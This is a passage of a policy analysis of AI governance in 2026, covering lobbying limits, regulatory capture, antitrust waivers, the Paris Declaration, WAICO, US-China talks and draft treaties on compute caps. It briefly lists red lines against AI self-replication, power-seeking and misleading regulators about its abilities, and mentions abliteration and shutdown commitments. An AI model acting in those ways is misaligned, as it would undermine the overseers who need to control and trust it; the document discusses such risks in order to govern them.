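US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby, and most research non-profits are charities under section 501(c)(3). A charity that chooses the standard spending test may spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. A charity that spends $2 million can therefore use $250,000 for lobbying. The allowance is capped at $1 million a year, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. Urging a legislator to adopt a particular bill counts as lobbying, while balanced analysis and advice given at a committee's written request generally do not.

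Groups that want to lobby more set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which has no such cap but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. That is why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, rather than the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047. Companies face no comparable limit on lobbying spending. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

Drafters on every side may have something to gain. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. SB 1047 would have created demand for safety testing. Critics pointed this out in 2024, and Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company. In 2023 Politico reported that a foundation funded by the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz was paying, through another organisation, for AI advisers in congressional offices. Anthropic's draft bill would regulate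 Anthropic itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A clause can be sound even if its drafter stands to gain from it. Companies know which duties are feasible, and some foundations pay for work that no one else would fund. But a legislator needs to know where the text came from. Model legislation should name its drafters, their employers and funders, and any provision that would bring one of them money or weaken a rule they already face. Staff can then send those provisions to someone with the opposite interest. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026)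 praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies after companies had called for regulation. Schiff might have sent that idea for the same kind of review.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics who make this charge worry that a leading company gains from rules that seem to burden it, because it can afford lawyers and auditors and withstand delays that would ruin a smaller rival. Officials who rely on that company's experts may also come to equate safety with the company's existing practices. The draft Anthropic circulated gives these concerns some support, since it combined weak government powers with protection from state laws.

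Supporters reply that the frontier bills put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, as SB 53 and RAISE already do. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to whoever had built a much stronger model, so it would delay the leader and let others catch up. Groups with no stake in an AI company want stricter rules than the companies do. ARI's coalition agrees with Sacks that companies should not write their own safety rules, but concludes that the government should set binding ones. The White House Accord, the alternative Sacks has promoted, leaves the companies to hire their own auditors.

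The charge is therefore much stronger against some clauses than others. A licence that only a few firms could afford would protect those firms, especially if it covered small developers. A public incident report or a government evaluator seems unlikely to do so. Critics of a bill should have to say which competitor a clause would exclude, and supporters should have to explain why the clause's threshold would not exclude that competitor.

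### The antitrust waiver, a window without a draft

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so companies that want to share test results or slow down together worry about lawsuits. By 2025 advocates had listed an antitrust waiver for safety cooperation among the ideas that nobody had drafted. The first version of SB 1047 offered a partial model. It would have required the Frontier Model Division to set up confidential forums where developers could share safety practices within antitrust law, but a state cannot waive federal law.

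In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. The request came when attention was unusually high, but Congress had no agreed text to take up. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement.

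A draft would have had to separate exchanges of evaluation methods and incident reports from agreements to delay training or release. The exchanges have precedents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and a 1984 law reduces the damages that research joint ventures can face if they notify the government. An antitrust waiver for safety exchanges could copy the structure of these laws, exclude prices and product plans, and expire after a few years. An agreement to delay training or release is much harder to exempt because it restricts output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Companies could use it to keep prices high or newcomers out. If a delay is worth having, a regulator can order it for every company, so the companies don't need an agreement.

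Having a text ready might not have been enough. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can issue guidance without Congress, and drafters could write it in weeks. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one from the chatbot subscribers, but companies could learn from it which safety talks the government considers lawful.

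## Choosing a form of international cooperation

Governments can cooperate on AI safety in at least seven ways, from a shared report on the evidence to a binding treaty. The forms differ in what they can deliver, who has to take part and how soon they can start.

| Form | What it can deliver | Who has to take part | Time to start | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | One account of the evidence | Scientists from many countries | About six months for a first edition | Governments with leading developers stop backing it |
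| Joint evaluations | Test results that several countries accept | Institutes with skilled staff, and developers who give them access | Months, where institutes exist | Institutes disagree about the same model, or get access only after release |
| Common standards | The same definitions and methods in different countries' rules | Standards bodies, and regulators willing to refer to their work | Two years or more | Companies follow the standard and regulators ignore it |
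| Incident channel | A warning before harm spreads | Two governments are enough | Weeks | Nobody answers, or the other side reads about the incident in the news |
| Declaration | A public position and a list of promises | Whoever is willing | Weeks | No signatory changes a law, a budget or a practice |
| Standing organisation | Staff and regular meetings that outlast any one government | Founding states, including one that will host and pay | One to several years | States join and take their real disputes elsewhere |
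| Treaty | Legal duties | Every country that could defeat the purpose by staying out | Years | Key states do not ratify, or break the terms at no cost |

These times reflect recent experience. The interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out six months after governments agreed on the project at Bletchley. The network of safety institutes issued its first guidance for outside evaluators 20 months after it was founded. Standards are slower, and according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), European bodies approved the first of their standards supporting the AI Act in summer 2026, about two years after the Act entered into force. The guidance and the standards both took far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier on cyber tasks.

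A declaration can be stricter than a treaty. China and 37 other countries have founded an AI organisation by treaty, but it apparently does not limit what its members build. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is not binding, yet the developers that signed it promised to be able to shut down their models.

### A call for an international body

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for stronger control of frontier AI in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a 21st country had joined by the next day. The US and China did not sign.

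The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

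Only a government can make testing mandatory, but the signatories asked companies to test and promised no legislation of their own. The three powers of the proposed institution would need very different resources. A few dozen specialists could draft standards. Verification would require access to companies and data centres, which the US and China would have to grant. Convening states at a threshold would require someone to choose the threshold and measure models against it. The Call leaves both open, along with what the states should do once they meet.

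Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted faster action. In *We must pressure AI companies*, he responded that companies must immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (Brakel, 2026). The Call does not mention recursive self-improvement.

### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

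Neither the US nor China signed, so the leading American signatories made promises that their own government had not. Only five of the Call's original 20 countries signed in Paris. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which joined the White House Accord in September, did not sign either.

The text has three commitments: a common framework for evaluation, responsibility for everyone involved in AI, and information sharing. Each contains several promises, some much easier to test than others.

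| Commitment | Promise | Who made it | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | All | Partly: a framework either appears or does not, but there is no deadline |
| Evaluation | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All | Yes, though the publisher decides what is sensitive |
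| Responsibility | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All | Only where an authority has a standard |
| Responsibility | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Partly: readers cannot see what a developer leaves out |
| Responsibility | Have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Developers | Yes, if the developer demonstrates it to an evaluator |
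| Responsibility | Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Governments | No: they only "recognize the need" |
| Information sharing | Share timely information on serious incidents and warning signs | All | No: they recognise its value and will explore whether a mechanism would help |
| Information sharing | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Governments | Yes, country by country |

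The shutdown promise is the most striking because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have accepted something close to the duty that state legislators dropped after SB 1047, though no court can enforce it. The words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but did not promise to prevent it.

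The promises to report incidents are the weakest, although exchanging warnings is among the cheapest and quickest forms of cooperation. One likely reason is that reporting one's own failures is embarrassing.

The Declaration does not mention public funding, and it refers to resources only in connection with developers' internal governance. Unless governments add funds for building and maintaining the shared repository, the work will probably fall to safety institutes, which have other duties and would have to pay for it from their existing budgets.

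The Paris text also sets no dates. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, by contrast, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The deadline made it easy to see who was late, and in March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies. The Paris signatories could make their text as easy to check by adding a date. A reasonable test for November 2027 would be whether the repository exists, whether each developer has shown an outside evaluator that it can shut its models down, and whether all nine governments have a working channel for whistleblowers.

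### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) traces the idea through a declaration in Shanghai in 2024 and a 13-point action plan in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Two weeks later, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

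The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by November. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first member to ratify it, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its priorities are more practical. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, list three:

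- helping developing countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research;
- matching countries that have technology with countries that want it, and encouraging open-source development;
- supporting the UN and its existing agreements on digital technology and development.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, finds only two organs in the WAICO agreement, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without negotiating a new treaty, but this seems unlikely to happen soon. Sun and Zhou report that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. Neither they nor the ministry mention testing models, inspecting developers or setting capability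 thresholds. WAICO might eventually write standards, as the Call's proposed institution would, but it has no evident way to check whether anyone follows them.

Western analysts disagree about how much WAICO matters. Participants at a Brookings meeting on 23 July thought it was more about optics than clear commitments, and said that it had no Western and few African members. The claim about African members seems inconsistent with the list of signatories, since 10 of the original 29 were African and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined within days. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a European think tank on Asia, one contributor worries about Serbia's membership. Another, Veronika Blablová, argues that it may be wrong to start by treating WAICO as a norm-setting body, because governance and standards are only one of its pillars.

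Critics are right that WAICO lacks commitments on frontier safety. For a government with few AI specialists, however, it matters more whether WAICO delivers the training, computing power and models. If its courses taught officials how to evaluate a model, they would meet one of the strongest needs for international cooperation, even though WAICO regulates nobody.

### What the US and China have agreed

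The strongest AI developers are in the US and China, so a common limit on frontier models would not work without both governments. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second under President Biden. Their one substantive agreement on AI from that period came when Biden and President Xi Jinping met in November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the November meeting.

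The talks resumed when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and President Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The centre, at Tsinghua University, has worked with Brookings since 2019, so their scholars kept talking in the years when officials did not. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also saw the visit as a sign of a more pragmatic approach to AI. After another summit in September, the US announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

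Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but little of what officials described afterwards is in writing. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is too vague to test. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

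US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But it appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), and without a text, a general in either country could not know which decisions the agreement covers.

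The incident channel could be useful soonest, provided its terms are clear. Each side needs to know which events to report, who will answer, how quickly, and whether the other side will treat a report as an admission of fault. A channel can still fail if one side doesn't answer, as happened between the US and Chinese militaries in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

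Warnings about AI incidents are harder to share because the people who discover the incidents usually work for a company, and a government can pass on a warning only after receiving it. The Philadelphia case showed how long a company can take to notice an incident. Stricter domestic requirements to look for and report incidents would therefore improve an international channel more than a faster telephone line would. Participants at the Brookings meeting suggested starting with narrow subjects, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models or how to report risks to the financial system.

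### What scientists contribute

Negotiators who disagree about the facts have trouble agreeing on rules, so a shared assessment can help even though it obliges nobody to act. Participants at the Brookings meeting noted that the categories in the *International AI Safety Report* (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law, so the report has given China and the US some common vocabulary. However, Time reported in February 2026 that the US had declined to back the second edition after backing the first.

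The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Some participants at the Brookings meeting thought the Dialogue had given governments of poorer countries their first real chance to shape global AI policy, while others found it abstract. The panel is set up for three years, but the Dialogue may convene only once more under its current mandate, so the panel could outlast the meeting meant to use its work.

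In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The governments' priority helps to explain why 38 countries have joined an organisation that promises training and technology. For the same reason, a global safety agreement that offers no help to poorer countries is unlikely to attract them.

Researchers in China have helped write some of the most specific proposals. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings for scientists, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese researchers have worked with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

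- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- cause its designers or regulators to misjudge its abilities.

In Venice that September, the group asked states to prepare together for emergencies. It proposed three minimum measures: registration of models, disclosure by developers, and tripwires, meaning agreed warning signs that trigger a response. These ideas are close to the Call's proposal, published two years later, to convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

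The red lines have different weaknesses. Governments could attach thresholds to the lines on weapons and cyberattacks, because evaluators already test AI systems for help with weapons and for cyberattacks. The line against "unduly" increasing power would first need a definition of "unduly". The line against self-improvement has become harder to apply as AI does more of the research at leading companies, because a person may approve each project without following most of the work.

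China's researchers also have a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence pivotal but expect domestic challenges and geopolitical tension to affect what it can do. China is outside the network of institutes, so joint evaluations with the association would need a separate arrangement. The association and a member institute could start modestly by running the same published test on the same open-weight model and comparing results, since neither would have to share anything secret.

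In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request carries weight because they know how development works inside their companies. The letter leaves open what the tools should measure and who could order a slowdown.

### Sharing safety research with a rival

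Many proposals for cooperation assume that rivals can exchange safety research without strengthening each other's AI. The usual precedent is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. Locks on Soviet weapons would make the US safer without making those weapons more powerful.

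Later cases were less encouraging. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but had decided not to share the locks because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a secret "kill switch". The US could therefore share the idea with its main enemy but could not share the equipment with a partner. Sharing an idea reveals little about the sender's own weapons, and the receiver can build a version it trusts.

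The comparison with AI holds for some kinds of research and fails for others. It can fail, for example, for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017, partly as safety work. The method later made chatbots much more useful and helped turn language models into a mass-market product. A rival that had received it in confidence would have gained this large commercial benefit as well as the safety benefit.

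Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. Applying similar questions to other kinds of research gives a rough guide:

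| What a country might share | What else the rival could gain | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for reporting an incident or pausing a test | Very little | Share |
| Methods for verifying claims about an AI system | Some knowledge of how to evade the checks | Share and test together |
| Ways to keep a model inside its test environment | Knowledge of the sender's defences | Share the design, but keep details of the sender's own systems private |
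| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | News of the sender's progress, and perhaps ways to cause harm | Share the method and a summary |
| Training methods that make models more reliable or obedient | Better commercial and military systems | Assume the rival's capabilities will improve |

Much of this research is public anyway, and researchers in both countries read the same papers. The decision matters mainly for what companies and governments keep secret.

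Research may be worth sharing even if it helps a rival, as Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs can illustrate. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of winning a race and a 90% chance that their AI would work safely if they won. One of them could share a method that raises the other's chance of safe AI to 95%. If the sharing country minds losing moderately (an enmity of 0.5), its expected payoff is 0.675 before sharing and 0.6875 − 0.425d afterwards, where d is the drop in its chance of winning. Sharing raises its expected payoff as long as d is below about 3 percentage points, or about 14 points at an enmity of 0.2. At full enmity, sharing never raises its expected payoff.

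The calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival will use a better safety method as an excuse to take more risks elsewhere. It also depends on having a working method to share. The nuclear locks did a simple job that engineers understood. AI researchers have no comparable way to keep a frontier model under control, so for now rivals would mostly share partial methods and reports of failures. The reports may be better to share, since they can help the other side avoid an accident without giving it a new technique.

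### Small clubs and universal bodies

A small group can move quickly because it needs only the agreement of its members. It can also offer members benefits that outsiders do not get, and the threat of losing those benefits can deter members from breaking the rules.

The Pax Silica group could work this way, though its purpose is different. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Brookings counts 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Participants at the Brookings meeting doubted what the group had to offer without a public plan. But they noted that, after the US government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to frontier US models. Washington could offer that access to countries that adopt a common testing rule.

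The threat would have little effect on China, which has its own models, and countries that disliked the terms could turn to Chinese suppliers. Some participants at the Brookings meeting worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would divide AI governance into two camps. That division is not yet complete, since Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, signed WAICO's founding agreement and endorsed the Call.

Universal bodies, by contrast, let every government take part. The UN's Dialogue, for example, is open to countries whose people may be harmed by models developed elsewhere. But a text that nearly 200 countries can agree on is usually weak, and the UN cannot make the US or China accept limits. Participants at the Brookings meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve substantive results without US–China cooperation on particular issues. One said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate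 the work of other institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra.

A club can also grow if it starts with the countries that control what it regulates. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in the mid-1970s with seven governments, including those of the US and the Soviet Union, after India tested a nuclear device. The seven agreed on common conditions for exporting nuclear equipment. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. The two superpowers could cooperate during the Cold War because both sold nuclear technology and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

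The closest parallel in AI is a group of countries that train frontier models or supply the chips for them. Such a group could limit the release of a dangerous capability only if the US and China were members. Without those two countries, the Paris signatories can still publish evaluations, agree on what counts as an incident and warn one another. They should keep the terms for joining simple enough that a government can sign up later without renegotiating the whole text.

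In the institution the Call proposes, universal membership makes most sense for scientific advice and help with testing. A smaller body should decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold, because a response may be needed within days. Countries outside that body will object that a few powerful states are deciding for everyone. Requiring the body to give all UN members the evidence behind each decision would partly answer this objection without making the body wait for their consent.

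## Writing the terms of an international agreement

No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become or how much computing power a developer may use to train one. Researchers have written several drafts, and negotiators who wanted such a treaty quickly would probably start from them. In every draft, the US and China have to join, but the drafts differ on most other points.

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The full draft text, from November 2025, has 15 articles and a commentary on each.

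Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and outlines a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let development continue unless a model's risks were unacceptable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this year-by-year scenario, the US and China make a deal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

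| Term | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely | Stop development that poses unacceptable risk | Slow progress so that safety research can keep up |
| Limit | Ban on training above 10^24 operations and on some research | Audits above a compute threshold, with pauses where needed | A ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
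| Exceptions | Case by case, for example for medical technology | None for an international laboratory | None described for either country |
| Who decides | The US and China, each with a veto | AI safety institutes | Governments, by bargaining |
| Response to breach | Clarification, then sanctions, then force as a last resort | States enforce the terms; no penalties listed | Each side can destroy the other's AI computing power |
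| Exit | 12 months' notice and removal of large chip clusters | No clause | No formal procedure described |

### Purpose and parties

The purpose clause matters most when the parties later disagree about whether the treaty has worked. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors then have to prove only that a training run was too large, not that the developer intended to build superintelligence.

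Governments may also want the same limit for different reasons. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments must agree on the underlying risk, as well as on the limit, to judge when the limit can end. A government worried about losing control of AI might want to lift a limit that another, worried about mass unemployment, wanted to keep. Naming the harms in the purpose clause would reveal this disagreement before anyone signs.

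Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. There is a solution in the nuclear field, where Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

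### The limit and its exceptions

Most of the drafts set thresholds based on training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, sets the lowest. Scholefield and colleagues compare it with those proposed by Tolga Bilge, who wrote a draft treaty on AI safety and cooperation; Trager and colleagues, who want international certification of countries; and the campaign group PauseAI.

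| Proposal | Restrictions or oversight begin | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | In a related paper, only an international consortium may train above 10^24 |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Ban above 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may train above this; ban above 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Developers need a licence |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Model size and expected capabilities also count |

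The highest starting point is 10,000 times the lowest, and all are below the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose 10^24 because it was slightly below what developers had used for models near the frontier in August 2025, which left some room for better algorithms.

The MIRI draft matches its training limits to a limit on chips. It requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their theoretical top speed, 16 of these chips would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a developer using a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not readily break the ban.

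Better algorithms would undo this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a sixfold rate, which would shorten this to about two and a half years. Developers could then train a model with that capability without telling anyone. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence and requires monitored training runs to use approved methods.

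Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but would keep research open to the public. When a reader wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another, one of its authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Open research makes a secret breakthrough less likely, but it also lets countries outside the agreement learn of any discovery.

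Existing models need a separate rule, since people have already downloaded many of them. The MIRI draft lets people keep using them but bans further training above 10^23 operations.

Exceptions need equally careful wording. The MIRI draft would let its technical body approve larger runs for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A developer could present a general-purpose model as a medical one because it answers doctors' questions. It would be safer to limit exceptions to models that cannot do much outside the approved field, and to require the developer to demonstrate this before a larger run. Scholefield and colleagues would cover both military and civilian models and would not exempt an international laboratory, which could otherwise build the systems the treaty aims to prevent.

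### Who decides

In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council of the US and China appoints a director-general to lead the technical body. The director-general can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Council decisions need both countries' agreement.

The double veto favors a country that wants a looser compute limit. A fixed limit weakens every year, so that country only has to veto every attempt to tighten it. The US and China could also each block a special inspection on their own territory. The drafters based these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

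The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives the technical decisions to safety institutes. They would set the compute threshold, test models during development and decide whether the risk was acceptable, and governments would enforce any pause. The institutes have relevant expertise, but most have no regulatory power, and China is outside their network. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Government staff would then often be judging their own country's companies. The proposal does not settle what happens when institutes disagree.

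Plan A has even less procedure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticises the plan's scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other before agreeing to a ban. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to give a rival power over their economies without knowing how they would settle disputes.

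One Plan A author replied that research transparency and the mutual threat would be an improvement even without a formal procedure, and invited better ideas. The critic still has the stronger argument about whether countries would sign. But written procedures can fail too. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the US blocked the appointment of new judges. A treaty should specify who appoints a replacement if a government refuses to.

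### Entry into force, breach and amendment

The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days from its entry into force to register their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites, but it has no article on when it enters into force. That omission could lead to long delays. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. An AI treaty could take effect once the US and China have both ratified it, with other countries joining later. In the US, ratification normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

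Countries could begin regulating before they ratify an agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules, according to an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). This would give China specific rules to copy, but the US would lose some of its lead if China declined. An expiry date for the American rules would limit that loss.

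Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence may sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, including those of a country that never joined. The council reviews the action afterwards, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

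The clause on the use of force is legally the weakest in the draft. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A training run is hard to describe as an armed attack, and a treaty cannot remove the rights of countries outside it. The council's reviews would also fail in the most important cases, because the US or China could veto a finding against itself.

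Rules for changing an agreement matter more for AI than for most subjects because the technology changes fast. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a particularly useful rule. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change binds all parties without new ratifications. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. By 1992, the parties had agreed to end almost all production and use in those countries by 1996.

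An AI treaty could borrow this distinction by requiring a vote to change a number and ratification to add a new kind of limit. The MIRI draft also separates technical changes from amendments, but the US and China control both. Other parties can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them, even though they would be bound by the changes. These countries can raise concerns at a review conference every three years, but that may not be enough to persuade them to join.

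### What exit clauses did in practice

| Treaty | Exit terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice; one country's notice ends the treaty for all | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006 |
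| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | The US left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Nobody left, but the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | One year's notice, after four years | Nobody left |
| New START (2010) | Ten-year term, one extension of up to five years; three months' notice to leave | The parties extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

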